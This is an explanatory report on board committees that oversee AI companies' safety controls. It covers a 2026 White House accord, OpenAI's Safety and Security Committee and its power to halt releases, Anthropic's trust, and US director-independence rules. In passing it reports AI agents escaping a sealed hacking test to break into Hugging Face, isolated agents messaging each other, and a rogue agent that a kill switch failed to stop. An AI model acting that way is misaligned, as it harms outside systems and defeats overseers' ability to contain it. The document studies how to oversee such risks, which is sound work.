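# Independent board committees that audit AI companies' safety compliance

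## What a board safety committee is and what AI companies have promised

A board safety committee is a group of a company's directors who oversee the safety of its AI systems. Listed companies have long had similar committees to oversee their accounts, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had one for safety since 2024. On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) with President Donald Trump. Each company promised to have an independent board committee oversee its safety controls and receive reports from the auditors of those controls. Some of the auditors will be the company's own employees, and the company will choose and pay the others.

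### How a board depends on management

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive and other executives, known as management, run the company and answer to the board. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that publishes principles of corporate governance, expects directors to guide strategy, monitor managers and oversee risk management, using "objective and independent judgement". It also expects them to secure an adequate return for shareholders, so the directors who might hold back a dangerous model are also responsible for the revenue it would have brought in.

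In the United States, executives and outsiders sit on a single board. The chief executive is usually a member and sometimes chairs it, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. The board therefore includes some of the people it is supposed to monitor, which is one reason to give sensitive work to a committee. A committee is a small group of directors who do a defined part of the board's work and report back to the rest. For sensitive work, companies generally want independent directors, who have no employment, financial or personal ties to the company or its managers that would bias their judgement. The exact test of independence varies between rulebooks.

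Independent directors work part-time. Most have another career or sit on other boards, they typically meet less than once a month, and most of what they know about the company comes from the papers management prepares for meetings. This makes it hard for them to check management's work, a difficulty economists call the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, who knows more about the work and has somewhat different goals, and the principal cannot easily tell whether the agent did it well. The standard example is a company's shareholders and its managers. On a safety committee, the directors are the principal and management is the agent.

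At an AI developer, information can be lost in small steps before it reaches the board's safety committee. Suppose testers see a model try to get round its restrictions in two of a hundred trials. A team leader judges this tolerable and records a pass. A risk manager reports forty passes and one concern in a summary, an executive turns the summary into a slide, and the committee sees a green square. Nobody has lied, but a director who wanted to challenge the result would first have to know that the two trials existed.

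A company may also have enormous financial reasons to release a model quickly even when testing has left risks unresolved, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. In what looks like a recent example, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills in July 2026. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the break-in. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the newspaper drew on company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. This is a secondhand press account of internal emails and does not establish what OpenAI's directors knew, but directors learn this kind of fact only if somebody inside the company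 tells them.

Apart from hearing from whistleblowers, a board has two main ways to learn what management does not tell it. It can have employees check the company's work and report to the directors, or it can hire an outsider to check it.

### The three lines model, and two senses of "internal audit"

Many large companies divide up this checking according to the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published the current version in 2020. One safety rule can illustrate how the work is divided: AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) must not reach the open internet while the company tests their hacking skills.

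The first line is the people who do the work and own its risks, in this case the engineers who run the hacking test. They build the sealed network, watch the agents' traffic and stop the run if something gets out. The second line is a safety or risk team that monitors and challenges the engineers. It writes the rule, decides how the engineers must prove that the seal holds, and objects if they start a test without that proof. The third line is internal audit. Months later, its staff pick perhaps twenty past tests and ask to see the proof for each one. They compare the network logs with what the engineers reported and check what happened to the risk team's objections. They then report their findings to the board, without needing the head of engineering's permission.

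Even an able risk team could not do this last job well. It wrote the rule and agreed to the method of proof, so it would be auditing its own decisions.

In the strict sense, internal audit is a standing team, separate from the work it checks, that reports to the board on whether the company's risk controls are adequate and effective. Its head, the chief audit executive, answers to the directors for the findings, and the profession has published standards for how such a team plans its work and supports its conclusions. People also use "internal audit" loosely for almost any check that a company makes on itself. That might include an engineer rereading a colleague's test results, a lawyer filling in a compliance checklist, or a red team, which is a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. These checks can be very useful, and a red team may well find a fault that no auditor would have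 found. But a red team does not establish whether the company acted on the fault, and if its members report to the executive in charge of the launch, the board may never hear of it.

Both kinds are self-audits because the company employs and directs the people who carry them out, although a proper internal audit team is more independent of the engineers than a red team is.

An external auditor is an outside body that a company hires to assess its controls or compliance. Either kind of auditor should produce assurance, which is a statement to the board or the public, backed by evidence, that controls work as claimed. A developer's blog post saying that its safeguards are effective is only a claim until someone other than the safeguards' designers examines the tests, logs and exceptions and signs the conclusion.

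### What the six companies signed

The Accord fills one page. The White House released it on social media, and its clauses appear word for word in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

- to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or from entering technical systems "in unintended ways";
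- to "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems;
- to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes its own assessment of whether they work as intended;
- to designate an independent committee of the board that oversees, and receives reports from, the teams operating the controls and the internal and external auditors, and that makes sure the company fixes what they find.

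The National Law Review commentary describes the commitments as following a standard design from other industries, which runs from management's controls through internal and then independent testing up to the board. The commitments are worded more loosely than that design, and they mention internal auditors only in the clause on the committee. For the internal team, the signatories did not use the word "audit" or require independence from the work being inspected, and they included the job of getting problems fixed. Getting problems fixed is second-line work, because an auditor who takes charge of a repair will later have to audit it. A company could keep this promise by building a true internal audit function or by renaming its existing safety team, but its directors would learn much less from the renamed team.

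The external auditor's task is narrow too. Checking whether controls operate as intended is a compliance review, which establishes whether the company did what it said it would do. An adequacy review also assesses whether the controls, if followed, are enough to contain the risk. The difference matters in practice because the large developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they apply at each level. A company that set its danger threshold too high could follow its framework fully and pass every compliance review. An ambitious auditor might interpret the Accord as covering adequacy, since the preamble mentions processes that make the technology itself behave as intended, but nothing obliges an auditor to interpret it that way.

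Sundar Pichai signed the "super intelligence" accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. All six signatories are part of management. The accord commits their boards to a new duty, but each board must still adopt it before a committee can carry it out.

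Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. According to the National Law Review commentary, it carries no penalty, puts no federal agency in charge of supervising compliance and creates no certification process. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies can still face consequences, whether or not they have kept their promises to the White House. OpenAI is defending a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and some states have begun to legislate on safety audits.

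### What the Accord leaves undefined

The signatories described both the external auditor and the committee as "independent" but gave no criteria for independence. They did not say whether a director who has invested in the company or used to work there may serve on the committee, or whether an audit firm may sell other services to a company it audits.

The Accord does not require committee members to understand how models are evaluated, or auditors to hold any qualification. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argued that the Accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect those who do the work properly from rivals who undercut them by doing it badly. The writer has a business interest in such rules, but the worry about price is reasonable, because a company that may hire any auditor can choose the one that charges least.

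The companies also need not publish any audit report, so the public may have to rely on their word that they passed. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes a related proposal in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In 2025, an investor advisory committee recommended that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, require those companies to disclose how their boards oversee their use of AI. Such a rule would let outsiders learn that a committee exists and how it works, but would not by itself give them the auditors' findings.

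The most serious gap is in what happens when a problem goes unfixed. The committee is to ensure that the company fixes whatever its auditors find, but the signatories set no deadline for fixes and did not state that the committee can stop a training run or a release. They also named nobody outside the company for the directors to tell if management disputes a finding, or accepts it and does nothing. The internal team has almost the same duty to see that problems are fixed, so each body could easily assume that the other is handling them.

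The signatories intend to fill in some of this themselves and have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that for now there is no common auditor or single testing method. Six competitors writing the standard for their own inspection have an obvious reason to make it easy. Crowell & Moring notes that they also run a legal risk, since plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

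The omissions could be those of a first draft. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was "a start", and the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. President Joe Biden brokered voluntary safety commitments with a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, and three years later the federal government was still relying on voluntary commitments.

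### The dates set in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies again, and the White House issued the first deadlines, which Reuters reported. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put its technical controls in place. The White House statement calls this plan "a roadmap and timeline"; *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the passage at greater length. The companies have committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

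The board committee has the least firm deadline. According to the statement, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the Accord, whereas the White House used the words "agreed" and "committed" for the auditor, the internal team and the standards.

The timetable puts the steps in an awkward order, because the auditor can start a month before the minimum standards it needs to audit against are in place. The controls themselves may exist only as a plan at that point. A committee that meets at the end of January could confirm that the company has hired people and written documents, but it would have little evidence on whether the controls work, because an auditor can test a control over time only after it has been running for a while.

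The job of the internal team and the external auditor also changed between September and December. In the Accord, they check whether controls are working. In the December statement, the companies form the team and hire the auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring models is the job of the first two lines, and an auditor who does it becomes part of the operation that the committee wants examined. The wording may just be loose drafting in a press statement, but if companies follow it, their committees could end up with two more groups monitoring models and nobody auditing the controls.

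It is also unclear which company's directors will sit on one of the committees. xAI signed in September, but in December the White House listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, among the participants.

The government also has a report due at about the same time. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at the beginning of February 2027. Its task is to coordinate federal policy, and Crowell & Moring's account of that task doesn't mention inspecting the companies' compliance.

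### The case for self-policing and the case against

Supporters of self-policing point to the companies' knowledge of their own systems, which regulators may lack. Trump, for example, told reporters that the models are very complex and that it is hard for somebody from outside to get into them. A duty to have effective controls and test them may also stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, which the next generation of models could make obsolete.

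Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, a research centre at Harvard, told the broadcaster NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, since the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. A company faces no legal consequence for breaking a voluntary promise. Under the Accord, the people best placed to notice a breach work for the company, take its fees or sit on its board.

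Both sides can accept that companies should check their own work. They disagree about how much anyone else should rely on the results, and so about whether a company's audit of itself, reported to its own directors, can be real oversight. To provide that oversight, directors would have to learn of a serious failure that management would rather keep quiet, understand it, and be able to make the company act on it.

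## Setting the committee's powers

A board committee has only the powers the board delegates to it. The board usually writes these into a charter, which lists what the committee oversees, what information it can demand, whom it can question and what it can decide. Charters are often vague about what the committee can decide. A committee that can only "review" and "advise on" safety might be unable to stop management from releasing a model its members think is dangerous.

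OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the most useful example. It predates the Accord by more than two years, and OpenAI has written part of the committee's authority into an agreement with a state government.

### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

OpenAI's board formed a committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on important safety and security decisions. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he helped review the work of people who reported to him. He also sat on the full board that received the recommendations.

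In September 2024, Altman left the committee and the board gave it an oversight role. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release, and it would receive regular reports on technical assessments and monitoring after release.

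The committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but it was to oversee launches "along with the full board". That wording does not make clear whether the committee could hold back a model if the other directors, including Altman, wanted to release it.

The next change came from outside OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside investors' returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states and could have opposed the plan. OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In 2025, while the attorneys general were still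 reviewing the plan, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new company.

OpenAI accepted the terms in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October 2025. Delaware issued a parallel statement the next day. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Even so, the agreements made those powers harder to remove. A board can rewrite an ordinary charter at its next meeting without telling anyone, but OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

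The coalition Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring, still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. But its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final terms a substantial improvement on the original plan, mainly because of the rules on safety decisions.

### What the committee may stop

Under the memorandum, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even if the model is within the risk thresholds OpenAI set for itself. This goes beyond a compliance review because the committee can hold back a model that has passed every test in the company's safety framework if it thinks the tests were not good enough.

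The memorandum expressly lets the committee halt only releases. It does not mention stopping a training run or the use of a model inside the company, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the committee has those powers. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", which supports a broad reading. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, and starting a dangerous training run could well be such an action. On a narrow reading, the phrase "up to and including" suggests that halting a release is the strongest measure available. The approval right is also supposed to match the committee's practice before the restructuring, when OpenAI had publicly described a power over launches.

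The contract probably settles the matter, but OpenAI has not published it or the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that first granted the committee its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked for both documents.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when the company was not considering a release. A committee that could stop only releases would have had no decision to make until after the damage was done.

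A weak clause on stopping training or deployment lets the committee advise management on whether a model is ready. A stronger one lets it delay a release, but if the delay expires after, say, 30 days, management only has to wait. Under the strongest version, management needs the committee's written approval before it begins a major training run, uses a model internally or releases it, and the committee can withdraw its approval later. If the full board can overrule the committee, it must do so by a recorded vote with reasons.

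Requiring the directors' approval for a launch is better than giving them a right to object, because the launch can't go ahead if they do nothing. If they can only object, it goes ahead unless they notice a problem in time.

The main argument against such a strong clause is that four or five part-time directors can't judge every training run at a company that starts many. They would either delay harmless work or approve whatever they received. Directors who approved a run would also share responsibility for it, and might be less willing to criticise it afterwards. A charter can reduce these problems by requiring approval only above a stated level of capability or computing power, while letting the committee halt anything below it.

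A stop order also has to work in practice. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety transparency work before he resigned, has written about an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. A careful charter would therefore require management to show in regular drills that it can shut down a run when the committee asks.

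Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's committee uses its power over releases. In November 2025 Kolter said that the committee could "request delays" but declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had led to delays on many other occasions. He said management had not pushed back.

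This is good evidence that a board committee can slow a frontier developer down, but it comes from the committee's own chair, and the public doesn't know which models he meant, what was wrong with them or how long they were delayed. Both times he spoke of requesting delays, although the memorandum lets the committee require them. Management's cooperation so far is encouraging, but we don't know what would happen if the committee tried to hold back a model the company badly needed to sell.

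### A foundation committee overseeing a company

The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The company that builds the models has its own board, and Kolter is not on it. He may attend all meetings of that board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the same papers as its directors, but he has no vote.

This arrangement protects the committee in some ways. The company's directors can't abolish it or rewrite its charter, because it doesn't belong to them. Kolter owes no duty to the company's investors. On safety and security, the memorandum requires both the committee and the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary company can't cite such a rule to justify turning down revenue.

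However, OpenAI's mission is a loose standard. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most work) benefits all of humanity. A director who believes that people benefit from getting better models sooner could approve a risky release for that reason and honestly claim to have ignored profit. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from November 2026, reports that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from the mission during the restructuring.

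As an observer, Kolter also has no vote on the chief executive's pay or dismissal, or on the company's budget. The committee's authority over the company depends on the unpublished contract. If management defied a stop order, the foundation could try to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors, since it can remove them and it alone appoints their successors. But the foundation's board would have to approve the replacements, and according to the scorecard, nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them would be voting on themselves. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed to its board and the committee in September 2026.

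The memorandum addresses this overlap with annual training, in which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers teach directors who serve on both boards about the duties they owe to each. Training may help directors recognise a conflict, but it does not remove the conflict.

A stock market listing would make the committee's powers more important. OpenAI filed a confidential prospectus in June 2026 and expects to list in 2027, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. The same article describes a memo in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that revenue would be the company's most important business metric, though he also promised to build safety and security into everything it did. The foundation keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can give up. Not For Private Gain calls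 on OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

### Subject matter

A charter that gives a committee oversight of "responsible AI" leaves management room to decide what counts. An executive could classify a model's odd behaviour as a product fault or a leaked password as an IT matter, and neither would reach the directors. A strong clause lists the activities the committee covers, including training, testing, internal use, release and protection of the model from theft. It also lets the committee settle disputes about whether a subject falls within its remit.

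OpenAI's wording is broad. The committee oversees the safety and security processes of the foundation and every affiliate it controls, and Kolter interprets this to include harm to users' mental health as well as catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. But OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security", and the committee's approval right depends on that definition. For example, Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. An executive could call that contract a commercial matter, while a safety director might consider it one of the most consequential uses of the company's models.

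### The right to information

A weak clause requires management to brief the committee before major launches and at other times "as appropriate". A strong clause entitles the directors to any document, log or test result they ask for. It also lists events that management must report unprompted and sets a deadline for each, because directors can't request records of an incident they don't know about.

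OpenAI's 2024 arrangements relied largely on briefings from company leaders. The memorandum also gave Kolter the right to receive everything that the company's directors regularly receive, and any further safety information they are given. This prevents management from telling the company's board more than it tells him, but it does not entitle him to information that management does not give that board.

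The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in suggest that a list of reportable events could matter a lot. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws largely on OpenAI's technical report, staff noticed as early as May 2026 that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what it meant. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

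Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know whether the committee heard about any of this at the time. A duty to brief directors before a launch would not have applied, because there was no launch. If the charter had given management, say, two days to report any failure to contain a model, the committee should have heard after the crash at the latest, before testing resumed. Directors could then have asked why the engineers thought testing could continue, though they might still have agreed.

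### The right to interview staff

Documents rarely record that an engineer thought a test was too easy or that a manager discouraged a colleague from raising a concern, so directors also need the right to talk to staff. In a weak version of this right, management chooses whom they meet and an executive stays in the room. OpenAI promised in 2024 that its committee would have regular contact with "representatives" of the safety and security teams, but did not say who would choose the representatives. In a strong version, directors can speak privately to any employee or contractor without telling management, and the company may not punish anyone for talking to them.

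OpenAI's treatment of outside assessors shows how much can depend on the detailed rules. In September 2026 Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In November OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that one of the four, Apollo Research, can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

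OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI has a fair reason to be careful with outsiders, who could leak valuable research. This reason is much weaker for directors, who already see the company's secrets. A committee that accepted the same rules would miss hearing from the employees it most needs to hear from, since an engineer who fears a manager is unlikely to ask the company's permission to complain about him.

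### Staff, budget and advisers

Directors might still lack the time to use the rights described so far, because they would need to read logs, choose whom to interview and work out whether test results mean what management claims. A strong charter gives the committee a budget that management cannot cut and lets it hire its own staff. The committee can also engage lawyers and technical experts at the company's expense without asking permission. Under a weak charter, it has to ask management for help.

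On paper, OpenAI's committee is well placed to get resources, because the company must give the foundation whatever staff, research access and technology it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. But it isn't clear that the committee has used this arrangement. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no public sign that the foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for its grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

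Not For Private Gain is an advocate, not a neutral observer. Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode, who co-wrote its report, had told the Associated Press a year earlier that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. The committee may have unannounced help. But if the company has lent it employees, they will know that they will return to work for the managers they have been examining.

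### Control over the head of internal audit

The chief audit executive needs more protection than anyone else the committee relies on, because the job is to bring directors findings that other executives may dislike. A clause entitling the committee to "receive reports" gives it little power if the chief executive appoints this person, sets their bonus and approves the audit plan. In a strong charter, the committee appoints and dismisses the chief audit executive, sets their pay, and approves the audit plan and budget. Management can only comment on these decisions.

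OpenAI's memorandum requires the company's board to have an Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors, but it does not mention an internal audit team for safety. A company's chief audit executive would normally report to such a committee. If OpenAI followed that practice, safety findings would go first to the Audit & Risk Committee, and the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board would hear them second-hand. Kolter could attend as an observer, but he would have no vote on whom to hire or what to audit. OpenAI could avoid this by having the auditor of safety controls report directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

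### Anthropic and the other signatories

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, on 26 October 2026 and listed in November. The two members of its board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article in The Standard about the filing, names them but does not describe what they can stop.

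Anthropic's more distinctive safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the board. This power comes from a single special share that carries no right to profits. The trust is supposed to have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. If the trustees thought a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade their appointees on the board to act, or replace them.

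*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong about the company's structure before the listing, says that both members of the safety and risk committee hold seats that the trust fills. This gives them some protection that Kolter's colleagues lack, because the people who can remove them do not run the company and should have no financial stake in it.

In practice, the trust can lose its majority by leaving a seat empty, even if the rules don't change. According to the same post, the trust controlled four of the seven seats in early October 2026 but had left one empty. The board therefore had three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it had not, and the chief executive could break a tie.

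Anthropic's seven co-founders also keep considerable power, because a company they own has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. After reading the prospectus in detail, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If he is right about the override, the trust protects the committee better against outside investors than against Anthropic's own leaders.

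Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed in the Accord to "designate" a committee, so each company can give the job to one that already exists. Stock exchange rules require listed companies such as Nvidia, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, to have an audit committee of independent directors with a written charter. Any of them could comply by adding a paragraph on AI safety to that charter. The committee would then have to divide its time between AI safety and the company's accounts, and its members would have been chosen for their knowledge of finance. At Meta, the chief executive could also replace the directors on the committee, because he controls most of the shareholder votes.

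| Company | Committee | Members | Powers | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board | Kolter (chair) and Christiano; D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman joined by September 2024 | Can require safeguards and halt releases; no express power over training or internal use | Proceedings confidential; the company owes an annual report on its mission and had published none by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain |
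| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee of the company's board | Narasimhan and Liddell | The Standard describes no specific powers; the trust elects a majority of the board | Prospectus names the members |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | The Accord requires one but names none | The Accord sets no criteria beyond independence | Under the Accord: oversee controls, receive auditors' reports and ensure fixes; no stated power to stop a model | The Accord requires none |

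### How safety frameworks score on oversight

A company can also describe its board's role in its public safety framework. Most developers had done little of this by December 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The governance criteria, one of four groups, covered decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board-level oversight, risk culture and transparency.

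Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. On governance the median was 20%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 75% on governance. That was the largest gap in any of the four groups. They suggested that governance may be easier to improve than, for example, AI risk analysis, because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries.

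Audit was especially weak, with seven of the twelve companies scoring zero on involving internal auditors. The researchers also found that companies tended to use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. A safety committee can't tell whether management has broken a framework written this way.

These scores measure what companies promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025, so it does not mention the committee's power to halt releases, which the memorandum confirmed six months later. Someone who scored only the framework would underrate the committee.

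The documents have also changed since the scoring. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and a European Union code. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the first policy, the Preparedness Framework. The older policy commits OpenAI to outside evaluations and covers models it uses internally, whereas under the newer one OpenAI "may" seek outside input and the rules apply largely to released models. In August 2026, after the break-in, OpenAI announced that it would update the Preparedness Framework as well. A committee reviewing OpenAI's compliance therefore has to decide which policy to apply, and management would find the newer one easier to satisfy.

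SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less in their published frameworks, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. If a company wrote its committee's veto into the framework, managers who ignored the veto could expose the company to a penalty. The fine would be tiny for a company like OpenAI, with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, but the state could then object as well as the directors. Management's lawyers will probably prefer to leave the veto in a private charter, so directors who want it in the framework will probably have to insist.

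## Choosing members who are independent of management

A committee's powers are worth little if its members are reluctant to use them. A director who relies on the chief executive for money, friendship or a seat on the board has a reason to accept a weak answer. The Accord did not define "independent", so each company can choose its own test.

A director can depend on management through employment, money, personal ties or the power to appoint and remove directors. Someone who ran the company's testing team last year may not want to criticise the tests. A lawyer whose firm advises the company could lose it as a client, and a close friend of the chief executive could lose the friendship. A director whom the chief executive recruited could lose the seat after one vote against management.

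American rules cover employment and payments in detail. Courts deal with personal ties case by case, and the power to appoint and remove gets much less attention. The strictest rules apply only to certain committees, mainly the audit committee, and no exchange has a rule for safety committees. If Google, Meta or Nvidia had its audit committee audit safety compliance, the members would have to pass the tests below, but if it created a new committee, it could appoint directors who fail them.

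### The federal ban on fees and affiliation

After accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which requires listed companies to have independent audit committees (section 301). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) implemented this requirement in April 2003 through Rule 10A-3, which bars exchanges from listing companies that don't comply. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence* summarizes the test for independence as two criteria, and the eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* gives the full wording.

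Under the first criterion, a member of the audit committee may not accept any "consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company or its subsidiaries. There is no minimum amount, so a $5,000 consulting job disqualifies a director. The ban also covers fees to a director's spouse or to a law firm, bank or consultancy where the director is a partner or executive. It does not cover pay for serving on the board or a fixed pension for past work.

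A member also may not be an "affiliated person", meaning someone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Control means the power to direct the company's management and policies. A person who is not an executive officer and owns no more than 10% of any class of voting shares is not treated as having control. Above 10%, whether the person has control depends on the facts.

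Two exceptions matter for AI developers. First, a director who sits on the boards of both a listed company and its affiliate may still join the audit committee if they have no other ties to either. When OpenAI lists, serving on both its foundation's board and its company's board would therefore not by itself disqualify a director. Second, a newly listed company needs only one independent audit committee member at first, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, could have a minority of non-independent members on its audit committee until late 2027.

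### The stock exchanges' limits

The exchanges add their own tests, which look back over several years. Under the rules of NYSE (2026), the New York Stock Exchange, a board must first decide that a director has no "material relationship" with the company. Whatever the board decides, a director is not independent if any of the following applies:

- The director worked for the company in the last three years, or a close relative was one of its executive officers in that time.
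- The director or a close relative received more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company in any twelve months of the last three years, leaving aside board fees, pensions and a relative's pay as an ordinary employee.
- The director works for a business that paid the company, or received from it, more than $1 million or 2% of that business's own gross revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three financial years. A close relative who is an executive officer there also counts.
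- The director has certain ties to the company's audit firm, or has been an executive at another business whose pay committee included one of the company's executives.

Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia list their shares, has similar rules. Its limit for business dealings is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater.

Administrative convenience strongly influenced these numbers. NYSE raised the pay limit from $100,000 to $120,000 to match the amount above which companies must disclose dealings with insiders, according to Hamilton (2008). FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards* describes how NYSE had also proposed looking back five years before it settled on three. Nobody established that pay above $120,000 is what compromises a director's judgement, or that loyalty to a former employer lasts three years.

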